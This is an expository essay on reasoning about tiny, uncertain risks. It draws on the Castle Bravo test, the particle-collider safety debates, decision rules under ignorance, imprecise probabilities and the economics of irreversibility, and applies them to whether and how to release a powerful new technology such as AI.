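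Nobody could have calculated the 15-megaton yield beforehand without knowing how lithium-7 behaved, but a reviewer with a list of the assumptions might have identified the weaker argument by asking what would happen if lithium-7 were not inert. Physicists also had a precedent for such a surprise. As *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes, measurements in the 1940s had unexpectedly shown that deuterium fuses about 100 times more readily with tritium than with other deuterium.

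The designers seem to have known that lithium-7 was a source of uncertainty. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein says he understands that they considered it but were unsure how well it would burn. They were already planning Romeo, whose fuel was mostly lithium-7, and the top of the range they gave it was nearly five times the bottom, compared with twice for Bravo.

The planners had warnings about the fallout too. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the clouds from Mike and another test, reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of Mike's cloud. The planners did not fully trust the theory that debris would stay trapped in the stratosphere, and they kept their rule that high-altitude winds should blow away from inhabited islands. But they left stratospheric debris out of the fallout forecast because they thought it would take more than 12 hours to land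 and would no longer be dangerous.

### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, they are assuming that their own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

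P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) means the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that the experts' figure is one in a billion, that their argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening if it is:

- The sound case contributes 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000, or about one in a billion.
- The flawed case contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million.
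- The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure.

Almost all the risk now comes from the chance that the experts are wrong, so making their calculation more exact would hardly help. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the particle physics laboratory CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the experts in the example replaced one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰, the total risk would fall by only about 1%.

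Ord and colleagues support the one-in-1,000 figure with an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals. This estimate is only a rough guide to errors in physics, because some retractions are for misconduct and many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

It is harder to estimate the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Part of their evidence was that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this kind of argument.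 Observers can exist only on surviving planets, so they would find their own planet intact even if most others had been destroyed. After correcting for this flaw, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, which was more reassuring than the original estimate.

### The dispute at Oxford

Toby Ord presented the idea at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, shortly before CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider. Critics feared the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano objected furiously: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that might threaten humanity's survival, not those whose results people could correct later. When the reporter asked Ord for another experiment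 that qualified, he could not think of one.

Mangano was right that every argument might be flawed, but correcting for that possibility makes a practical difference only when the claimed risk is tiny and the harm would be enormous. In an example from Ord and colleagues, the correction might raise a risk from 10% to 10.001%, an increase too small to worry about. They also answer the charge that they would prohibit even dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

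Under that answer, people still have to decide which mechanisms are plausible, and that was hard to do for the collider. Some physicists had taken seriously the possibility that it would create black holes, but they expected any black hole to evaporate at once. Ord later told the reporter that he put the overall chance of disaster between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Someone else could accept the formula but choose a much lower probability of disaster given a flaw. The collider has since run without destroying the Earth, but that doesn't show which estimate was better, because even Ord's highest figure implied a 99.99% chance of survival.

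### How to test a bound

Mangano had already helped to produce the kind of evidence that Ord wanted. He and Steven Giddings had published three connected arguments about black holes at the collider:

1. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate rapidly.
2. If they did not evaporate, they probably could not lose their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have been trapped in bodies such as the Earth, which have survived.
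3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime, or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three arguments each had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But if all three relied on an assumption that had a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, and would fail if it were, the chance of all three failing would be at least one in 10,000. A reviewer should therefore look for shared assumptions before relying on the number of arguments.

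Agreement between weak arguments also helps little. Before Bravo, Navy scientists had also forecast its fallout by scaling up measurements from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Their map, like the official forecast, showed the inhabited islands out of danger. But Bravo was more than 13,000 times as powerful as the Nevada explosion, and it took place on wet coral instead of dry desert. The planners knew they could place little confidence in the comparison.

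A reviewer also needs a list of assumptions, noting whether each makes the feared outcome look more or less likely. The ones that make it look less likely need the strongest evidence. People can easily leave out an assumption that seems to be a fact about the equipment. In 2026, for example, some AI evaluations that developers had assumed were isolated from the outside world turned out not to be. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to find faults in the safety case.

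Even a careful list will leave something out, so a bound needs a margin for errors nobody has thought of. No formula gives the right size for this margin, but past surprises in the same field are one guide. After the Bravo test, the organisers extended the exclusion zone to a circle 850 miles across. It is often easier to add protection that works whatever the cause of the error. Before the Mike test in 1952, planners knew almost nothing about fallout from such large explosions, so they moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Before Bravo, they had a forecast that the inhabited islands would be safe, and they did not evacuate the people of Rongelap.

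## How to choose when only the range is known

Moving the people of Ujelang onto a ship was a fairly easy choice, because a temporary move was a small hardship compared with the risk from fallout. Choices about a new technology are often harder. The option with the greatest possible benefit may also do the most damage if things go badly, and planners who know only the range of outcomes cannot tell which to expect.

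Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies release a powerful new technology. Its advisers have narrowed the possibilities to a good future and a bad one, but can't say how likely either is. These invented payoffs show how much society would gain or lose:

| Option | Good future | Bad future |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 100 | −200 |
| Release in stages | 60 | −40 |
| Hold back | 10 | −20 |

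A staged release delays a technology's benefits but lets the government stop if it sees signs of harm. Holding back has a drawback even if the technology turns out to be harmful, because other countries may go ahead with it.

No option is worse than another in both futures, so the government can't immediately discard any of them. Manski (2023), in *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty*, points out that maximising welfare is then logically impossible, because the best option depends on something the planner doesn't know. The planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

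### Four rules

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst payoffs are −200, −40 and −20, so the government would hold back, which has the −20. It would do so even if a staged release brought 60 million in the good future instead of 60. Some precautionary principles resemble this rule.

In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, suggested choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future. In the good future, immediate release is best, so a staged release has a regret of 40 and holding back has a regret of 90. In the bad future, holding back is best, so immediate release has a regret of 180 and a staged release has a regret of 20. The maximum regret is therefore 180 for immediate release, 40 for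 a staged release and 90 for holding back, so a government following this rule would release in stages. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule, known as minimax regret, to elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

Minimax regret can also favour a mixture of policies. If the government released the technology at once in a tenth of the country and in stages elsewhere, the payoffs would be 64 and −56, and the largest regret would fall from 40 to 36. Splitting the release this way works only if each region's gains and losses stay within the region, as they might with a medical treatment but not with a dangerous virus.

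Equal weighting is a much older idea that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace and others before him. If the government has no reason to think one future is more likely than the other, it gives each a probability of one half and compares the averages. The averages are −50, 10 and −5, so it would release in stages.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951. The planner chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for each option's best payoff and gives the rest of the weight to its worst:

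- Release at once scores 100α − 200(1 − α), or 300α − 200.
- Release in stages scores 60α − 40(1 − α), or 100α − 40.
- Hold back scores 10α − 20(1 − α), or 30α − 20.

Holding back scores highest when α is below 2/7 (about 0.29), which includes maximin, where α is 0. A staged release is best between 2/7 and 0.8, and immediate release is best above 0.8.

| Rule | Release at once | Release in stages | Hold back | Choice |
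|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −200 | −40 | −20 | Hold back |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, lower is better) | 180 | 40 | 90 | Release in stages |
| Equal weights (average payoff) | −50 | 10 | −5 | Release in stages |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.2 | −140 | −20 | −14 | Hold back |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.9 | 70 | 50 | 7 | Release at once |

A planner who knows only the range can therefore justify any of the three options from the same payoff table.

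John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi had a disagreement of this kind in political philosophy. Both asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own position in it. Gajdos and Kandil observe that the two began from similar assumptions but reached opposite conclusions. Rawls concluded that people would judge a society by its worst-off members, which is a form of maximin, while Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare.

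The list of options can matter as much as the rule. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) points out that planners can apply a formal rule only after somebody has listed the options and divided the future into possibilities. If nobody had thought of a staged release, planners would choose to hold back whether they used maximin, minimax regret or equal weights.

### Testing the rules

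One way to test a rule is to check whether it still gives sensible answers when the problem changes slightly. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), an early study for the RAND Corporation, compared rules by the general conditions they satisfy. Maximin, minimax regret and equal weights each violate a condition that sounds reasonable.

Suppose that allies promise the country aid worth 200 in the bad future, whatever it decides now. The payoffs in that future become 0, 160 and 180. The three options' worst payoffs are now 0, 60 and 10, so a government using maximin would switch from holding back to a staged release. Yet the aid is the same for every option, so it seems to give no reason to change the decision.

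Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the government's choice even if the government rejects the new option. Suppose an adviser suggests a fourth option, spending heavily on defences against the technology, with payoffs of −50 in the good future and 60 in the bad one. The best payoff in the bad future rises from −20 to 60, so every other option's regret there rises by 80. The largest regrets become 260 for immediate release, 100 for a staged release, 90 for holding back and 150 for the new option. The government would now hold back instead of releasing in stages.

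When a planner weights futures equally, the recommendation depends on how the planner divides them. If an adviser splits the bad future into accident, sabotage and war, each with the same payoffs as before, the good future gets a weight of only a quarter. The averages become −125, −15 and −12.5, and the government should hold back. Another adviser could split the good future into five versions and recommend immediate release, though neither adviser has learned anything new about the technology. Analysts who simulate many futures and count each run equally can have the same problem.

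Manski is not convinced that planners should choose a rule by tests of this kind. The tests check whether someone's choices would be consistent across hypothetical problems, but do not measure whether a particular decision is good. A government with three real options may not care what it would have done with four. It can also be reasonable for a choice to depend on which other options are available. For example, a polite guest may refuse the last biscuit on a plate but take one when there are two.

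### The Arrow and Hurwicz theorem

In 1972 Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz published a theorem about what remains if a planner insists on several of these tests at once. It grew out of work that Hurwicz had begun in 1951. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates their conditions, which in plain language are:

1. **Consistency.** The planner ranks all the options, and adding or removing one doesn't change how the others compare.
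2. **Symmetry.** It makes no difference which future has which label.
3. **Duplicates.** It makes no difference if someone splits a future into several that have the same payoffs.
4. **Weak dominance.** An option that is at least as good as another in every future ranks at least as high.

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that a planner who accepts all four conditions must rank options by their best and worst outcomes alone. If one option's best and worst outcomes are both at least as good as another's, the first option must rank at least as high.

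*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. With 60 as the best payoff and −40 as the worst, it goes as follows:

1. With two futures, an option that pays 60 and −40 is as good as one that pays −40 and 60, by symmetry.
2. Split the second future into two duplicates. The options now pay (60, −40, −40) and (−40, 60, 60), and they are still equally good.
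3. By symmetry, (−40, 60, 60) is as good as (60, 60, −40). So (60, −40, −40) is as good as (60, 60, −40).
4. Take any option that pays (60, x, −40), where x is between −40 and 60. By weak dominance, it is at least as good as (60, −40, −40) and no better than (60, 60, −40). Since those two are equally good, it is as good as both, whatever x is.

The theorem excludes many decision rules using conditions that sound almost trivial. Equal weights violate the condition on duplicates and minimax regret violates consistency, as the examples above showed. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule remain, along with more complicated ways of combining the best and worst outcomes.

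A planner can narrow the choice of rule by adding further conditions. Suppose one option yields 100 in the first future and 0 in the second, another yields 0 and 100, and a compromise yields 50 in both. With an α of 0.8, the Hurwicz rule gives the first two options a value of 80 and the compromise only 50. A planner who accepts the condition that a compromise between two equally good options should never be worse than either will reject this ranking. Maskin reports Milnor's proof that adding this condition, with some more technical ones, leaves only maximin.

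But that proof has limits too. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) found that Milnor's conditions still lead to maximin when the set of possible payoffs differs between futures, provided that those sets overlap. This result doesn't cover the government's table, where every payoff in the good future is positive and every payoff in the bad one is negative, so the sets don't overlap.

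The theorem is hard to accept when there are many futures. Suppose one option yields 60 in 99 futures and −40 in one, while another yields −40 in 99 futures and 60 in one. The theorem implies that they are equally good, but nearly everyone would choose the first.

*An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, reprinted 1977) does not assume a fixed list of possible states. Without such a list, saying that an option does well in 99 futures out of 100 is meaningless, since somebody may have described one future in 99 ways. This is a fair answer for complete ignorance, but people who list futures usually know something about them and tend to separate possibilities that differ in ways they think important. The 99-in-100 example may seem absurd mainly because readers find it hard to imagine knowing nothing.

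There is a more basic conflict with dominance. Step 3 of the proof implies that (60, −40, −40) is as good as (60, 60, −40), although the second is better in one future and no worse in the others. Most people would say that the second must therefore rank higher. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy this stronger form of dominance together with consistency, symmetry and the condition on duplicates. He concludes that we must reject the condition on duplicates. If he is right, the main objection to equal weights applies to every plausible rule.

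Another response is to give some weight to the outcomes between the best and worst. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) attributes the conflict with dominance to ignoring those outcomes. But a reader of the earlier post on Hurwicz suggested that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to decide how much weight to give them.

### The case for a single probability

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think planners should never be left with a range of outcomes and no probabilities. Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, doubts that decision-makers in real situations are ever unable to assign probabilities, and thinks every rule for deciding without them is terrible.

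In his example, two people find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and one offers the other a bet. The second person pays a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, and otherwise receives a million pounds. Under maximin, the second person should refuse, because the worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny. The example is decisive against maximin as a general rule, but not against the alternatives. Minimax regret favours the bet because the regret from refusing could be a million pounds, while the regret from accepting is at most a penny. The Hurwicz rule also favours it if α, the weight on the best outcome, is above about one in a hundred million.

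Assigning probabilities also shows what the government needs to find out. If the chance of the good future is p, the expected payoffs are 300p − 200 for releasing at once, 100p − 40 for releasing in stages and 30p − 20 for holding back. These are the Hurwicz scores with p in place of α, because each option does best in the good future. The government should therefore hold back if p is below about 29%, release in stages if it is between 29% and 80%, and release at once if it is higher. It doesn't have to know whether p is 45% or 55%, so even a rough judgement may be enough. A Bayesian can reasonably ask how the advisers know so much about the payoffs and nothing about the probability.

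Any particular value of p is hard to justify when there is little evidence. Equal weights are the obvious starting point, but they require deciding how to divide the future into states. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He admits that this would probably produce an enormous number of states.

Schwarz objects that it could also lead to terrible advice. Suppose you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and must bet on whether the next one will be black. A raven could be many colours other than black, and some possible option would pay differently for each colour. If each colour counts as a separate state, equal weights would favour betting against black.

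He finds it more promising to give two possibilities equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. The 1,000 ravens are evidence for black, so the problem disappears. But someone who follows this advice is using evidence to form degrees of belief, and no longer has a rule for deciding without degrees of belief.

A planner can also group possible futures by how they affect the decision. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply, which divided possible climates into those in which the existing reservoirs would meet demand with at least 95% reliability and those in which they would not. Scientists may find it easier to give credible probabilities for two broad categories than for hundreds of detailed climates. But the second category covers everything from a slight shortage to a severe one, so it is harder to say how bad that outcome would be. The threshold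 also gives no reason to think the two categories are equally likely.

### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers and economists prefer imprecise probabilities, which include every probability that the evidence allows. A planner using one might say only that the chance of the good future is between 20% and 60%.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gave a well-known reason to think that people reason this way. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if the probability of black is below a third, and the second only if it is above a third. No single probability fits both preferences, but a set of probabilities can if people judge each bet by the lowest chance of winning that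 the set allows.

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) presents the case for imprecise probabilities before arguing against it. In its example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to justify believing that the chance that the next item is toothpaste is exactly 54%, however clever the observer is. It's more natural to say the chance is between 10% and 80%.

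With a range of 20% to 60%, the government can rule out immediate release, which has a lower expected payoff than a staged release at every probability in the range. But holding back is better than a staged release below 29% and worse above it, so the government can't choose between them if it requires an option to be best across the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* defends this kind of indecision as an honest description of someone whose evidence is inconclusive. This doesn't much help a government that has to act, and delaying the decision may amount to holding back.

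It could break the tie by choosing the option with the highest expected payoff at the least favourable probability. At 20%, holding back has an expected payoff of −14 and a staged release has −20, so it would hold back. If the range began at 30%, holding back would have −11 and a staged release −10, so it would choose a staged release. Few experts could say why the lower limit should be 20% and not 30%, so both limits of an imprecise probability may be as arbitrary as the single number they replace.

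The widest possible range, 0% to 100%, has a different problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose the government runs a trial and gets a result that is twice as likely in the good future as in the bad one. By Bayes' rule, a prior probability p of the good future becomes 2p/(1 + p). A range of 20% to 60% becomes 33% to 75%, and a staged release is now best across the whole range. But 0% and 100% stay the same, so the widest range doesn't change, however many trials the government runs. The usual reply is that nobody should start with a range that wide. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

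Elga's own objection concerns a series of decisions. He imagines two bets on a claim H, offered one after the other:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Suppose someone is offered two bets on a hypothesis H, one after the other. Bet A wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if it is true, and bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single probability for H will take A if it is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she will always take at least one. But if she can say only that the probability is between 10% and 80%, each bet could have a positive or a negative expected payoff. It seems she may then reasonably refuse A and later refuse B, even though she knew in advance that taking both would leave her $5 better off. A foundation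 could make the same mistake by refusing to fund defences against a technology and then refusing to fund the technology itself, if the two grants together were sure to do good.

Betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range would prevent this, but Elga objects that it defeats the purpose of using a range. If the evidence can't justify a probability of exactly 45%, it can't justify paying up to exactly $45 for a ticket that is worth $100 if H is true.

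Other philosophers found a rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Elga acknowledged this in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think this rule has counterintuitive results elsewhere. They instead defend imprecise probabilities by arguing that Elga's standards of rationality are too strict and that refusing both bets can be permissible. A planner who sees the whole series in advance can also compare complete plans and see that taking both bets is better than taking neither. The objection is therefore most serious for organisations that make each decision separately.

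The dispute continues because much can depend on it. Some people argue that we know so little about the total consequences of our actions that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Elga and rejects that argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities.

Imprecise probabilities are also harder to score. The interval score rewards forecasters for reporting the intervals they believe in. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proof that no single-number score for imprecise probabilities can guarantee that forecasters always do best by reporting exactly what they believe. This makes it harder to discourage forecasters from giving a wider range than they believe.

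### Talking past each other about AI

People who agree about the arguments for a risk may still give very different numbers, because they disagree about what a number should include. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two norms for this in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023). People who follow inside-view norms report what their own model of the world implies, while those who follow Knightian norms adjust that figure for possible flaws or gaps in the model. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might put the chance of cooperation at 0% under inside-view norms and at 10% or 30% under Knightian norms.

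Ngo thinks the adjustment is reasonable because people often ask the wrong questions about the distant future. Someone asking 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would probably have left computer science off even a careful list of rivals. He bases the size of the adjustment on the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long its author has studied the subject and how many successful predictions it has produced.

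Ngo imagines a conversation in which one person says there is a 90% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and another replies that nobody can predict the future that confidently. The first person has thought about it for a long time and sees hardly any plausible way to survive, but the second never asks why, because the number already sounds absurd. Both end up frustrated. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

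He recommends that people describe their model instead of the world. If someone says "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", listeners can discuss those paths, whether they would translate the statement into a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of catastrophe. People who give a number should explain how much Knightian uncertainty it includes.

This is good advice for starting a conversation, but Ngo also claims that the disagreement often has little effect on what people should do. In the government's table, the disagreement would change the decision. The government should release at once if the bad future has a 10% chance, release in stages at 50%, and hold back at 90%.

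One commenter argued that the disagreement is often about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified, not just about communication. On this reading, Tyler Cowen wants people to stay optimistic under such uncertainty because that has worked in the past, while Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong way to reason about AI. Another commenter pointed out that doubting a model is reassuring only if the alternative is reassuring. Suppose two people agree that certain arguments have a 50% chance of being sound and, if sound, imply a 95% chance of catastrophe. If the arguments fail, one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 60%, so their overall estimates are 48% and about 78%. With the payoffs in the table, the first should favour a staged release and the second should favour holding back, although they trust the arguments equally.

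## The argument that uncertainty is a reason for caution

Uncertainty about what a new technology will do is not enough to justify caution, because the technology may turn out better than expected as well as worse. People who call for caution often give uncertainty as their reason, so their argument needs another premise. Some economists and philosophers add that nobody could undo the decision to adopt the technology, others that the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and others that a safer alternative is available.

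### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions about developing natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked whether planners should build a ring road through the public forests around Paris. Their argument runs:

1. Nobody can undo the choice at an acceptable cost.
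2. Its consequences are uncertain.
3. People will learn more about them if they wait.
4. By acting now, people give up the chance to use what they would have learned.
5. An irreversible action therefore has a hidden cost, which they should count before going ahead.

Suppose a government can release a technology now or wait a year, and can't withdraw it once it is out. The technology has a 60% chance of a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of a loss of 120. Waiting would mean a loss of 5.

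| Policy | Good case (60%) | Bad case (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait, learn nothing and then release | 95 | −125 | 7 |
| Wait, learn which case holds and release only in the good case | 95 | −5 | 55 |

If the chance of learning is q, waiting is worth 7 + 48q on average. That is more than the 12 expected from immediate release when q is above 5/48, or about 10%. A government with a one-in-five chance of learning should therefore wait, even though immediate release has a positive expected payoff.

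Economists call the 48 the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as the average of the best payoffs in each possible case, minus the highest average payoff from any single choice. Ignoring the cost of waiting, a government that learns the truth gets 100 or 0, which averages 60. Without learning it, the highest average it can get is 12. The difference can never be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made otherwise. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Henry proved that even risk-neutral planners will make irreversible choices too often if they replace uncertain payoffs with their averages.

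Uncertainty can be a reason to wait, but an irreversible action may still be worth taking, as Arrow and Fisher themselves say in a statement quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985). In the example, if waiting cost 20, the government would need a 42% chance of learning to justify it. If waiting cost more than 48, the government should release at once even if it was sure to learn. Caution can also have irreversible costs. The OECD points out that a policy may require equipment that has only one use, and nobody can recover the money spent on it if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

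*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, every sector of an economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. But the technology may be harmful, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they begin with a 40% chance that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would take five years on average to cause a disaster. Their estimate that it is harmful falls to about 20% after five uneventful years and about 8% after ten.

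The best policy in the model is to start with few sectors and add more as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster can justify slower adoption. They assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology has more potential for harm. The benefits lost during a short delay are also small compared with those that would come later.

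### If people can learn only by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that some harms may appear only when the technology is used. People would then learn nothing about those harms by waiting, and faster adoption could be the best way to learn about them.

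If the payoffs in the example are spread evenly over two years, the technology yields 50 a year in the good case and −60 a year in the bad one. If a year of full use reveals which case holds, and the government can then withdraw the technology, immediate release yields 100 in the good case and −60 in the bad one, for an expected payoff of 36. If the government waits a year instead, it learns nothing and gets only one year of use, for an expected payoff of 6. Immediate release would be worth trying even if the chance of harm were 60%.

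If the government can't withdraw the technology, a partial release may be best. Suppose the chance of detecting harm in the first year equals the share of the country that has the technology, as in Gans's model, and that the government extends the release to everyone if it finds no harm. Starting with about 62% of the country then gives the highest average payoff, 15.4, compared with 12 for releasing it to everyone at the start.

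Fisher and Hanemann had replied to an earlier form of this objection. They agree that if people can learn only by going ahead, the case for going ahead with at least part of a project is stronger. But they doubt that this is usually so. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth exploiting, whereas biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. Even when some development is necessary, a small amount may reveal most of what people need to know. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example where the reason to wait can disappear, because only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

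Which side is right therefore depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives dangerous chemical advice, but they can't learn there how millions of users will change a labour market. Learning from use also works only if society survives the harms it reveals. Gans's main examples are job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which people can observe and respond to. If the first visible harm were a catastrophe, it would be too late for the government to prevent it by withdrawing the technology.

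### Losses with no known limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the mere possibility of catastrophe can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presents a result known as the dismal theorem. In plain terms:

1. Nobody can put a firm upper limit on the damage.
2. Extreme outcomes are so rare that past observations can't show how rare they are. Once people allow for this, the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Such a distribution has a heavy tail.
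3. The poorer people become, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them, without limit.
4. That value can therefore grow faster than the probability falls, which makes the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption infinite.
5. An analysis that leaves out the extremes can't be trusted.

The second step is statistical. If outcomes follow a bell curve and people know its exact spread, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from ten observations, they must allow for it being larger than it looks, and the chance rises to about 1 in 3,700. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number it stays heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

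Weitzman's example was global warming. He assumed a 5% chance that doubling the amount of greenhouse gases in the air would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He thought their crudeness made the problem worse, because knowing less about the extremes means a heavier tail.

He put a very large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation, so he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing warming. Governments similarly put a value on preventing a death when they decide how much to spend on road safety. His result depends heavily on the value he chose, which nobody knows how to measure.

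William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under very strong assumptions. Heavy tails are not enough by themselves. Suppose each further halving of consumption is one-eighth as likely as the one before. If an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable with each halving, each halving adds half as much to the unit's expected value as the one before, and the total is finite. If it becomes 16 times as valuable, each halving adds twice as much as the one before, and the total is infinite.

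Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, first disputes the assumption that the value of preventing a catastrophe has no limit. If it were unlimited, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could wipe out all consumption, however small the chance that it would hit the Earth. Societies in fact accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be extremely expensive.

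He then questions whether the tails are heavy enough for the theorem to hold. Looking at ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he found that output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of them and by more than half in about 1%. He calculated from how the frequency of falls declined with their size that the theorem would hold only if an extra unit of consumption became at least 16 times as valuable with each halving of consumption, which is more than economists normally observe. But the very largest falls had a heavier tail than the rest. The data also cover only national disasters in a world that otherwise kept working, so they cannot show how often a whole civilisation collapses.

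Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of 22 studies instead of combining their evidence, and used Antarctic ice cores to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already argued that an upper limit on warming would not resolve the disagreement, because nobody knows how much damage such warming would do.

Nordhaus's most important point for technology policy is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. An infinite expected loss from asteroids wouldn't help anyone choose a policy if nobody could deflect the worst ones. The argument therefore supports caution only if caution makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe. If a technology might also prevent a catastrophe, holding it back could have a heavy tail of losses too.

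Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the mathematics. His practical point does not depend on infinite quantities. If releasing the technology in the first example also carried a 0.1% chance of a loss of 100,000, the average payoff would fall from 12 to about −88. With a 0.01% chance, the average would be about 2 and release would still be worthwhile. The decision would depend on which of these tiny probabilities was right, and the government might have no evidence to tell. Nordhaus agrees that analysts must sometimes pay close attention to such events, though he had found "no loaded gun" to show that they dominate climate policy in the way the theorem describes.

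### The precautionary principle

Governments have written caution into law and treaties without relying on this mathematics. The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars them from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm that could be serious or irreversible.

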